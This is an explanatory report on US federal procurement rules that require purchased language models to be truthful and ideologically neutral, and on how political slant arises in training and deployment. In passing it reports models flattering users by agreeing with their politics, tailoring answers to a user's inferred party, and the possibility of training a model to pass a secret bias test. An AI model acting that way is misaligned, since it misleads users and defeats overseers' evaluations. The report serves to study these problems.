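# Government requirements that AI be free of ideological bias, and how product designers can meet them

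## What the rules ask for and how a chatbot comes to have a political slant

Since July 2025, United States government agencies may buy a large language model (LLM) only if it meets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An LLM is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces written answers to users' requests. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on LLMs. President Trump set the condition in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which he signed on July 23, 2025, and which calls the two principles the Unbiased AI Principles. The White House budget office's memo M-26-04 later gave agencies instructions for applying them. In October 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy reminded acquisition leaders that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

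### The wording of the principles

Truth-seeking means that an LLM must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". This covers a question about last year's unemployment rate or a request to assess a treaty, but apparently not a request for a campaign speech or a limerick. The model must also put accuracy and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". That wording permits hedging where the evidence is thin or conflicting, but not where it is good. Telling these situations apart requires someone to decide which information is reliable, and the order provides no test for that.

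The ideological neutrality requirement covers both models and developers. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DEI is only an example, but the order names no other dogmas and does not define "ideological dogma". It does list what DEI includes in AI: suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how images and text represent the races and sexes, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Few people would defend a model that distorts facts, but the item about concepts is much harder to apply because the order does not distinguish explaining an idea from endorsing it. A model that explains to a student what psychologists mean by unconscious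 bias has in some sense incorporated the concept.

Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs". On a natural reading, "encode" covers any way of building a judgment into the product, including the choice of training examples or an instruction. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban considerably, since an unplanned slant does not breach it. Such a slant might still count against the model under the requirement that LLMs be neutral tools, which does not mention intention, although its use of "manipulate" suggests it.

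The order allows even a deliberate judgment if it is "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A judgment is prompted when the user asks for it, so a chatbot may give a staffer the conservative or the socialist case for tariffs on request. It is readily accessible when the user can easily discover it, and the order lets vendors meet that condition by disclosing documents about the model.

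### Why the White House issued the order

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" a person even if doing so would stop a nuclear apocalypse.

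The order names no company, but the pictures match a well-known failure of Google's Gemini. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes that failure as possibly an overcorrection for racial bias in training. Gizmodo also links the apocalypse answer to Gemini. Two of the three examples concern images, but the principles apply to LLMs, which the order defines by their "natural-language responses". The order left it to the budget office to say when agencies should consider applying the principles to other kinds of AI.

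According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan designed the order, and Sacks told reporters that of the ideologies at issue, "really DEI is the main one". Government Executive (2025) reported that a senior official on a press call offered few details about how the government would screen for it.

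The demand came out of a wider strategy that the administration published the same day. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of that strategy, recommends that the government contract only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the plan was not formally binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the order as putting this recommendation into effect. "Top-down" means much the same as "intentionally", since the complaint is about views that somebody in charge has put into the system.

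The plan also says that government policy should not interfere with free speech in AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with a test of ideology. The order addresses this conflict by covering only the AI that the government buys, so companies that don't sell to agencies have no obligations under it. It says that government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. Companies that do want to sell to agencies may face considerable pressure, because future federal contracts could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a technologist named Sahota in WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

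### From raw text to a political answer

Because so much depends on intention, it matters where a model's political slant comes from. Political slant here means a systematic tilt in a model's answers toward one political side, as found by a stated test. An LLM's training begins with pre-training, which uses enormous collections of writing to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. At this stage, the model does not yet answer questions. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a model asked for the capital of France is likely to continue with another question, such as what the capital of Germany is.

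Given the start of a political sentence, such a model will finish it in whatever voice seems to fit. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, ran 84 sentence openings through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in both its raw and finished forms. The raw model completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that federal DEI programs were a good idea and also the law. These completions could arise without anyone at Meta planning them, because the model was imitating the people who write sentences that begin that way.

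However, the text a model imitates is politically lopsided. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the openly published training data of three model families and used two LLMs to classify them. Most had no political lean. Among those that did, about 5 percent of the pre-training text, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The paper also compared the data's positions on eight policy issues with the models' positions on 239 statements from European voting guides, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This does not prove that different data would have produced different opinions, but it makes it plausible that models pick up a slant from their training data without anyone intending it. A developer who picked or dropped sources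 for their politics would be acting intentionally. It is harder to classify a developer who knows the ratio and leaves it alone, and the order does not address that case.

Post-training, which teaches a model how to answer, involves many more human decisions. Developers first show the model examples of requests with good replies. In the version Timoneda describes, they then have it write between four and nine answers to the same request, and human raters rank them. A separate model learns to predict the rankings, and the LLM is trained to write answers that this model predicts will rank highly. The raters follow guidelines, and some developers publish the principles behind their model's behaviour, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. According to Timoneda, whoever writes such rules has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion,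 and whose views deserve consideration.

The usual visible effect of post-training is that the model avoids taking sides. Tam's finished Llama called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and set out arguments for and against. It gave balanced or descriptive text for every political prompt, whereas the raw and finished versions hardly differed on how to cook a steak. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, reports a similar effect. Neutral responses rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent after post-training in Google's Gemma, from none to 11.4 percent in Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in Alibaba's Qwen. But Tam also found that the partisan pattern in the raw model's internal workings survives in the finished model, cut off from the output. Tam argues that the pattern can affect the output again, for instance when a model infers a user's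 party and tailors its answers to please them.

Post-training can also introduce a slant. The example replies that Ceron and colleagues examined contained little political content, but it leaned left by more than six to one. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace one kind of bias entirely to post-training. They gave seven pairs of raw and finished models short accounts of clashes between two countries and made them choose which side had acted more justifiably. Most raw models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven had moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. Qwen moved by far the most, with its odds of siding with China rising from about even to roughly 18 to one.

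This is hard to reconcile with Ceron and colleagues' finding that the direction of a model's opinions is already present in most raw models. However, they studied domestic policy, while Bladon and Bent studied disputes between states and acknowledge that their raw models may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal. Bladon and Bent also tested only seven models, of which only Qwen ended up strongly favouring China. Both stages of training can probably contribute. A shift toward the home country does not show that anyone ordered it, since raters and rule-writers may have passed on the answers that seemed sensible to them.

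The clearest evidence that a slant can arise without anyone wanting it comes from an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained scoring models, like those used in post-training, solely to reward true statements over false ones. They used four sets of everyday facts, science questions and similar material, after removing the little political content they found. When the models scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matched topics, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 cases, although right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Quirks of style may explain the result for one of the four sets of facts, but the researchers found no explanation for the other three. This result suggests that a developer who pursued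 only the order's first principle could end up violating its second.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the standard goals of post-training, that a model be helpful, honest and harmless, already contain assumptions that correlate strongly with liberal principles. If that is right, a company that deliberately trains its model to avoid demeaning people also gives it a political slant, even if it did not intend to. Whether the company has "intentionally encoded" an ideological judgment then depends on how an official describes what it did. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which unintentionally teaches models to agree with users, so the same model may lean left for one person and right for another.

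In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix. The next day a new version answered that the biggest threat was low birth rates, according to Brookings.

The product built around a finished model can also introduce political slant. The system prompt, standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user's message, may say how to treat political topics. These instructions are deliberate, but their political effect is not always intended. For example, if a chatbot is told to rely on official sources, its slant will depend on who runs the offices that publish them. Many chatbots also search for documents and base their answers on what they retrieve. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth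 Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, when Brookings tested it. It still came out left of centre on two political quizzes, so deliberately choosing sources does not guarantee the expected slant.

Finally, classifiers block certain requests before the model sees them, and filters alter answers before they reach the user. A refusal is neutral if it applies to everyone alike. Timoneda tested this with 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user's politics varied at random. On abortion, Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with anyone else. The result doesn't show whether a rule, a rater's habit or a filter was responsible. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. An agency trying to judge intention from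 a model's answers has the same problem.

### Who decides what is partisan

The designer has to make some of these choices whatever the order says. Sahota gave the example of a chatbot that tells people vaccination against measles is important. "Is that now a politically charged discussion?" he asked. If the rule-writers class the question as political and have the model present two sides, they risk failing the demand for truth, but if they class it as factual, some users will see the chatbot as partisan. Okolo, a researcher at Brookings, told Michigan Public (2025) that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning or "woke". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection to a later federal contract clause that lets the government test models for unsolicited ideological content. She said in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026)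 that this phrase "could mean very different things to different people".

The order's own list shows how hard it is to be neutral. The parties disagree about whether systemic racism is a fact about American institutions or a dogma, and the order lists it as a dogma. A defender could reply that the order objects to building the concept into a model's answers and leaves users free to ask about it. That distinction works when a user asks what the term means, but not when a user asks why Black and white Americans differ in wealth, because the answer has to give the concept some weight or none. The order has no such list for abortion, tariffs or policing, so the people who write the model's rules must decide for themselves what a nonpartisan answer would be, and the official who buys the model may disagree.

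## How federal contracts turn the principles into duties

The contract determines what that official can do about a disagreement. Executive Order 14319 gives instructions to agencies, but a company owes the government only what it has agreed to, so each agency has to turn the two principles into contract terms. Those terms vary among agencies, most importantly in whether a vendor is responsible for its intentions or for how its model behaves.

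A made-up case helps to compare them. A company sells an agency a chatbot that leans toward lower taxes. When staff ask for a neutral summary of the debate over the top rate of income tax, the chatbot gives more space and stronger evidence to the case for cutting the rate than to the case for raising it, even when they reword the request. Nobody at the company planned this. The system prompt does not mention politics, and nobody chose training examples for their politics. Such a slant is plausible, since Fulay and colleagues trained scoring models only to rate true statements above false ones, and those models rated right-leaning statements about taxes above left-leaning ones.

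### The budget office's memo

Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) on December 11, 2025. It covers executive and military departments, independent agencies, and wholly government-owned corporations, and it applies to any LLM they buy, however they deploy or modify it.

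The memo does not bind national security systems, such as those for intelligence work, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there as far as practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies that take a model under a free, open-source license need not apply the requirements, but they should check how well the model fits the principles before using it. Agencies must consider whether to apply the memo to LLMs they build themselves and to other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

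Since the memo was issued, every new solicitation or order for an LLM has had to include contract terms on compliance with the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying policies, which must include a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Vendors must also offer a feedback channel, which can be a general inbox. The memo expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Terms a vendor has already signed would not expire with it.

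The memo mostly requires vendors to provide documents. Its appendix has a minimum list and a longer one for agencies that want more assurance. The memo tells agencies to label the relevant items "material to eligibility and payment", so a vendor who fails to deliver them may lose the contract or the money. The label is meant to support termination for default when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" after the agency has identified noncompliance. Neither list requires vendors to show that a model's answers are neutral. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, calls the guidance relatively limited because it rules out no particular model and only obliges the vendor to explain how the model is built, trained and modified.

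The company with the tax chatbot has therefore probably complied once it hands over honest documents, because the memo repeats the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments and the company encoded none. Its position becomes harder to defend when an employee reports the tax answers and the agency asks for a correction. If the company refuses, it is knowingly leaving a slant in place. The memo does not settle whether that counts as encoding the slant, so it is unclear whether there is any noncompliance to correct.

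### What Interior and Energy wrote

The Department of the Interior added very little. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), a policy signed in January, requires contracting officers to make sure that any LLM the department buys complies with "the Unbiased AI Principles outlined in Appendix A" of M-26-04. The principles are actually on the memo's first page, and Appendix A contains the lists of documents. The policy supplies no contract clause, so each contracting officer has to work out the wording, consulting the department's lawyers as needed. It also doesn't set up a channel for staff to report biased answers, though Interior may have created one elsewhere.

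The Department of Energy wrote a full clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, about two months after OMB's deadline. The policy applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying, a narrower scope than M-26-04's, and it treats office software such as Word as a possible exception. For now, it also excludes the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's laboratories. The department said it had not yet worked out which research models the policy should cover.

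Where the clause does apply, it requires much more than documents. It redefines ideological neutrality as the absence of a systematic tilt for or against any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint" when the user has not asked for a particular viewpoint. The contractor must "ensure" that these default answers neither promote nor disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The clause mentions intent only in an additional ban on deliberately putting partisan framing into answers to ordinary informational questions.

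The contractor also has to test for systematic bias, where feasible with paired prompts, in which the tester writes the same request from opposing political sides and compares the answers. The tests must also look for demographic bias, which fits the order's objection to models that discriminate by race or sex. The contractor has to verify compliance again each year, or on another schedule that the government sets. The clause is less clear about who writes the tests, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". This matters because the choice of test questions largely determines what counts as a slant.

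The tax chatbot breaches this clause even if its maker did not intend the slant, because the slant is systematic and appears by default. If the Department of Energy finds the bias material, the company must propose and carry out a repair, at no cost to the government, by adjusting the model or its configuration. If the company fails to comply, the department can send a written notice and set a deadline for a corrective plan. After that, it may withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions, record the failure in evaluations that other agencies may consult when awarding contracts, or terminate the contract. Contractors must also put the clause into their subcontracts at every level.

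Energy's clause is stricter about neutrality than about accuracy. The contractor promises a neutral result, but warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. This could cause trouble when the evidence favours one side. Suppose economists had good evidence that a particular tax cut would reduce revenue, and a party's platform held that it would raise it. An accurate answer would disadvantage the platform's viewpoint. The clause has no exception for accuracy, so the contractor would have to argue that reporting a well-supported finding does not count as promoting a viewpoint.

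### GSA's clause and its two drafts

The Energy Department's letter applies only to that department's purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government use to buy products and services, including the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing set of agreements with approved vendors. GSA's wording therefore affects many more purchases.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released in March, copied the principles almost word for word. It weakened them by requiring only "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed them. But it also made them stricter by leaving out the executive order's exception for ideological judgments that the user asks for or can easily discover. Read literally, the draft would have barred a contractor from offering users a menu of political viewpoints.

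GSA published a second draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) found that it relaxed most of the March terms but tightened this one. The new draft dropped the words "commercial efforts" and required contractors to ensure compliance. It no longer named DEI as an example of a dogma, but it listed ways ideological content might enter a model's answers, including the selection of training data, further training on chosen examples, system prompts and retrieved documents.

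In late September, GSA issued a third version that dropped most of this. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the ban on embedding partisan judgments had disappeared, along with most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". The clause took effect on October 19, although contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add it to the MAS contracts in an update scheduled for November 6.

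| | March draft | June draft | Clause issued in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the contractor | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | Ensure both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual and objective answers |
| Ideological neutrality | Required, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Required, with no example | No express duty |
| Government testing | At any time, with no obligation to disclose the tests | At any time, with disclosure only if GSA cites bias as grounds for adverse action | The government keeps the right to test, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
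| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap as a share of contract value | Cap of 25 percent of the affected order |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four kinds of company | Terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |

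Under the March draft, the maker of the tax chatbot could have argued that it didn't intend the slant and had tried to prevent it, for example by testing political questions before release. The June draft would have removed the defence based on effort. The company might still have argued that an accidental slant is not manipulation, but that draft included a duty to ensure neutrality, and its list of routes included the company's own selection of training data.

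Under the clause now in force, the same chatbot does not breach any neutrality duty. If each of its statements about taxes is accurate, it may well satisfy the whole clause. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize "objectivity", and an official could argue that a one-sided summary is not objective. But the contractor only has to show that it made those efforts, which it can do with records of its design decisions and tests.

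The government may still test the chatbot for unsolicited ideological content and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved performance issues. A contractor can now meet all its obligations and still lose the customer because a test finds content it never promised to avoid. It must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. In practice, even a contractor with no express duty of neutrality will have to measure bias, at least to know when an update has increased it.

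### The objections and what GSA changed

Critics mainly complained that the principles' requirements were unclear. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the June draft, including to its unbiased AI principles. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also named the principles as a key concern in a joint letter.

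GSA responded to this objection by cutting the text. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" and told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, but the clause no longer lists those principles. A contractor that receives such a request will have to consult the executive order to learn what it should have tested for.

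GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase McSherry criticized as vague. She accepted that the government should evaluate models for bias, but worried that officials could use the phrase as a pretext to label content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the duty to be accurate and objective gave officials some room to pressure vendors, though much less than the earlier drafts had.

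"Unsolicited" at least resembles Energy's idea of default behaviour, since it exempts what the user asked for, but the word doesn't specify how much the user must ask for. A request to summarize the tax debate solicits some ideological content, because the debate is ideological. The chatbot's fault is that it supplies more of one side than the other, and a test that only checks for political content in answers to nonpolitical questions would miss it.

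Integrators, which build and sell products based on other companies' models, had a different complaint. The March draft made these contractors responsible for the conduct of every "Service Provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even one with no contract with the integrator. If our tax chatbot were an integrator's product, the slant would be in weights that the integrator did not train and perhaps could not see. The integrator could use a system prompt to request balance, filter the answers or switch to another model, but it could not retrain the original and might not be able to find out why it was slanted.

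The June draft divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers and gave each its own terms. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted that the requirements still had to pass down the entire chain, to companies that might have no part in the main contract. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that some of those companies might not even know they were supporting federal work. The problem was worst for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and have little reason to sign an agreement with an integrator they have never met. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association, called the obligations for these developers unworkable.

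Nvidia proposed a simpler rule, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted it. The clause now passes down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose open weights run on the integrator's own servers handles none, so it has no duties under the clause. The integrator is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it can show compliance with written attestations from subcontractors and records of its checks. For the tax chatbot, the integrator has to show reasonable efforts with a model it did not make, while the company that could retrain the model may have no duty.

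M-26-04 already warns agencies that a reseller or integrator can provide only the information and product changes that the original developer is willing to support. It leaves agencies to "consider these nuances" without telling them what to do when the developer refuses.

Contractors also objected to how the government would test their products. *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, lists these evaluations among members' concerns about the March draft. The coalition, an association of companies that sell to the government, also warned that needless burdens would drive companies out of the federal market. The draft treated the government's benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, as government data that the government had no obligation to disclose. It said only that the government "may" give the contractor the results.

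There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass without changing how it answers anything else. But a contractor that knows only that its chatbot failed cannot fix the fault or argue that the test itself was slanted. Someone at the agency has to decide how a neutral answer about taxes would read, and secrecy protects that decision from challenge. Under GSA's June compromise, the agency would have disclosed the evidence when it relied on bias to take adverse action, which is when a contractor most needs it. That may still be too late, since the contractor would learn what had worried the agency only when its contract was already in danger.

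GSA also reduced contractors' risk from termination. The March draft made contractors liable for all reasonable costs of removing a system if the agency ended the contract for breach of the principles. The June draft capped those costs and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. With the final cap of 25 percent, a contractor on a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000 in removal costs, in addition to losing the work.

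### The Pentagon's approach

In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". The strategy gave the department's chief digital and AI office 90 days, until April 9, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion in buying decisions. It did not define objectivity, and *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, criticizes it for making an undefined term a primary procurement standard.

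The two halves of that instruction could treat the same chatbot differently. Tuning is deliberate, so the ban would not cover the tax chatbot, which nobody tuned toward lower taxes. But a benchmark measures only answers, so the chatbot might score badly on one that included tax policy and lose the sale to a competitor, without anyone having to show that its maker did something wrong. A company that loses a sale on a buying criterion has not breached a contract, so it gets no notice and no time to fix the problem.

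In October, the department added three templates. According to Harper, they are a form on which the office that needs the AI selects how much transparency to require, standard wording listing the documents bidders must submit, and contract language that buyers can insert into the description of the work. John Tenaglia, the contracting official who issued them, wrote that they were meant to help staff "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, and that the military services and agencies could tailor the language to the context and risk of each purchase. The Army and the Navy could therefore set different terms for the same tax chatbot.

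### Intention and effect

The same chatbot therefore fails Energy's clause but probably passes M-26-04. The opposite result is also possible. Suppose another developer writes a hidden instruction to favour lower taxes, but the model's training offsets it and the answers come out balanced. The developer has done what the order forbids, although it could argue that the judgment never reached the model's outputs. The model would still pass Energy's test of default behaviour. This is plausible, since Truth Search's conservative sources did not give it a conservative slant either.

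The two tests also need different evidence. To prove intention, an agency would want the system prompt, the guidelines for human raters, the reasons for choosing training examples and perhaps internal messages. The developer holds nearly all of this. To prove an effect, the agency needs only the product and a set of questions, but somebody has to choose the questions and decide how large a difference is too large. Both tests require a political judgment, either from the official who decides whether the developer's purpose was ideological or from whoever designs the measurement.

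A test of intention gives developers a reason not to check their models, because a developer that never checks its model's tax answers cannot be said to have known about them. Energy's approach avoids that problem but makes a contractor liable for patterns it may not know how to remove, particularly if it bought the model from someone else. GSA's duty of reasonable efforts lies between the two. It doesn't punish accidents, but a contractor that had never tested its model would struggle to show that it had made an effort. However, GSA applied that duty to factual accuracy and objectivity and dropped the neutrality requirement, where the duty would have been more useful.

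A company that sells one model to several agencies will find it easiest to design for the strictest buyer. At present that means meeting Energy's standard by testing default answers on political subjects, correcting differences that persist, and keeping the results. During the comment period, Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to examine how their systems handle politically sensitive questions and to discuss this with their model suppliers. They also suggested recording each time a model declines a request relevant to government work. Such a record is useful under any of the texts because it shows what the contractor knew and when.

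### Buying under GSA's clause while M-26-04 still applies

GSA's clause no longer includes terms on ideological neutrality, so other agencies have to supply their own. M-26-04 still requires them to include terms on the Unbiased AI Principles in every order for an LLM. Tillipman observed that GSA's options were limited while the executive order remained in place.

An agency could read M-26-04 narrowly, because the memo calls for contract requirements "addressing compliance" with the principles "as explained in Appendix A", and the appendix is mostly about obtaining information. On this reading, the agency would ask for the minimum documents in its solicitation, mark them as material to payment and judge for itself whether the model complies. GSA's clause would help because it keeps the duty to supply documents related to the principles. It would not be enough alone, because it requires them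 only on request, and M-26-04 obliges the agency to make that request.

The other course is to add a neutrality term to the individual order. Energy already has a clause for this, and the Pentagon's buyers have templates. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA's clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, which does not obviously prevent an agency from asking for more. But a contractor that had welcomed GSA's retreat could then face the duty again in a stronger form, and the tax chatbot would again be in breach. Interior's policy seems to require some version of this, because under it contracting officers must ensure that the models themselves comply.

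The texts also differ in scope. Will reports that GSA's clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, while Energy's letter lists the Microsoft Office programs as an example of software that may be exempt. An assistant built into a word processor could therefore be subject to GSA's duty of reasonable efforts but not to Energy's much stricter clause, even though staff at either agency might use it to summarize a tax bill.

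### Ending a contract

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agency has already ended a contract on these grounds. M-26-04 reserves termination for a vendor that refuses to correct identified noncompliance, and Energy's clause requires a written notice and a repair period before the serious penalties. An agency that dislikes a model's politics can act less visibly by suspending use under GSA's clause, declining to extend the contract or choosing a competitor next time. None of these requires it to prove a breach of the principles. Removal costs also do not deter an agency that lets an order run out.

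The government's most public break with an AI developer was reportedly over what the government could do with a model, not over ideological bias. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* dates the March draft to just after the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, reportedly in a dispute over terms that would have let the government use them for "all lawful purposes". The March draft addressed the same issue by granting the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barring AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies. GSA removed both provisions in June, when it also tightened the neutrality duty.

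## What vendors must disclose, and how far disclosure counts as compliance

The executive order lets a vendor keep a deliberate political judgment in its product if it discloses the judgment. Section 4(a)(ii), as published in the Federal Register, required OMB to let vendors meet the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". It also required OMB to avoid making vendors disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. The disclosure option is probably the order's most useful provision for designers, because publishing an instruction is much easier than proving that a model's answers are neutral.

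### What disclosure excuses

The neutrality principle contains no separate transparency requirement, so the one mentioned in section 4(a)(ii) is evidently the principle's exception for judgments that the user can readily find. Disclosure therefore excuses only deliberate judgments. For example, a developer that instructs its model to favour lower taxes breaks the ban if it hides the instruction, but qualifies for the exception if it publishes the instruction where users can read it.

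Publishing the instruction may not be enough to comply. The truth-seeking principle has no exception for disclosure, so a chatbot that exaggerates the benefits of a tax cut violates it even if a published prompt told it to exaggerate. An official could also call the instruction manipulation, which the order forbids separately. The developer would answer that the disclosure exception is pointless if the government can ban a disclosed judgment as manipulation. That seems the better reading, but the order does not settle it, and section 4(b)(i) still directs agencies to require compliance with both principles.

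Vendors also cannot enforce section 4(a)(ii), which is an instruction to OMB in an order that creates no rights against the government. How OMB carried out that instruction therefore matters more. Vought's memo, M-26-04, tells agencies to get enough information "to determine whether that LLM complies". It never states that disclosing a judgment is enough to comply. Under the memo, the documents are evidence for the agency to weigh, and an agency could read a system prompt that openly discloses a judgment and still decide that the model fails.

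It may also matter who sees the disclosure. The exception covers judgments that are accessible "to the end user", but a vendor's documents normally go to a contracting officer. An agency can share them with its own staff, but members of the public who use its chatbot will never see the contract file, so a careful designer would also put the relevant instructions on a page linked from the chat window.

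Disclosure has less effect at the Department of Energy. The department's letter repeats the disclosure exception in its definitions, but the clause contractors sign exempts only answers for which the user explicitly requested a perspective. The instruction to favour lower taxes would breach that clause even if the chatbot displayed it on the opening screen. GSA's current clause no longer bans partisan judgments, so vendors don't need the exception there.

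### The minimum list

M-26-04 requires agencies to request four things whenever they solicit an LLM. One is the acceptable use policy, usually written by the model's developer, which defines appropriate and inappropriate uses. It governs customers' behavior more than the model's, so it might forbid mass-produced campaign messages without indicating how the model answers a question about abortion.

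Agencies must also request model, system or data cards. These summarize the training process, the risks the developer identified and how it responded, and the model's scores on standard tests. Vought's memo says that few vendors produce all three kinds, and its "and/or" wording apparently lets a vendor submit just one. Energy's clause uses "data card" to mean a description of data handling, privacy and security, which would not help a buyer find out whether the training text leaned left.

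The other two items are the feedback channel and resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides. None of the four has to contain the system prompt or political bias test results, although a card may include such results. A vendor that wants the benefit of section 4(a)(ii) should therefore supply the prompt or specification that contains the judgment, even if the agency doesn't ask for it.

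### The longer list

An agency may ask vendors for more information when its planned use calls for it, and the memo lists chatbots for the public as a likely case. For other products, the agency may want less information about politics. For example, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, according to the memo.

Most of the additional items concern training and instructions. The agency can ask what the developer did that affects how accurate answers are and how well they are grounded in sources. It can also ask for the system prompt, particularly the parts about information that is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". That last phrase comes close to describing a contested question, one that divides informed people along political lines and that evidence alone does not settle. A developer's instructions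 on politics therefore belong in this disclosure.

The agency can also ask what kinds of output the filters restrict and how the developer guards against bias through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. Filters may contain judgments that the prompt does not. If a filter blocks jokes about one religion but allows them about another, a buyer wouldn't learn this from reading the prompt.

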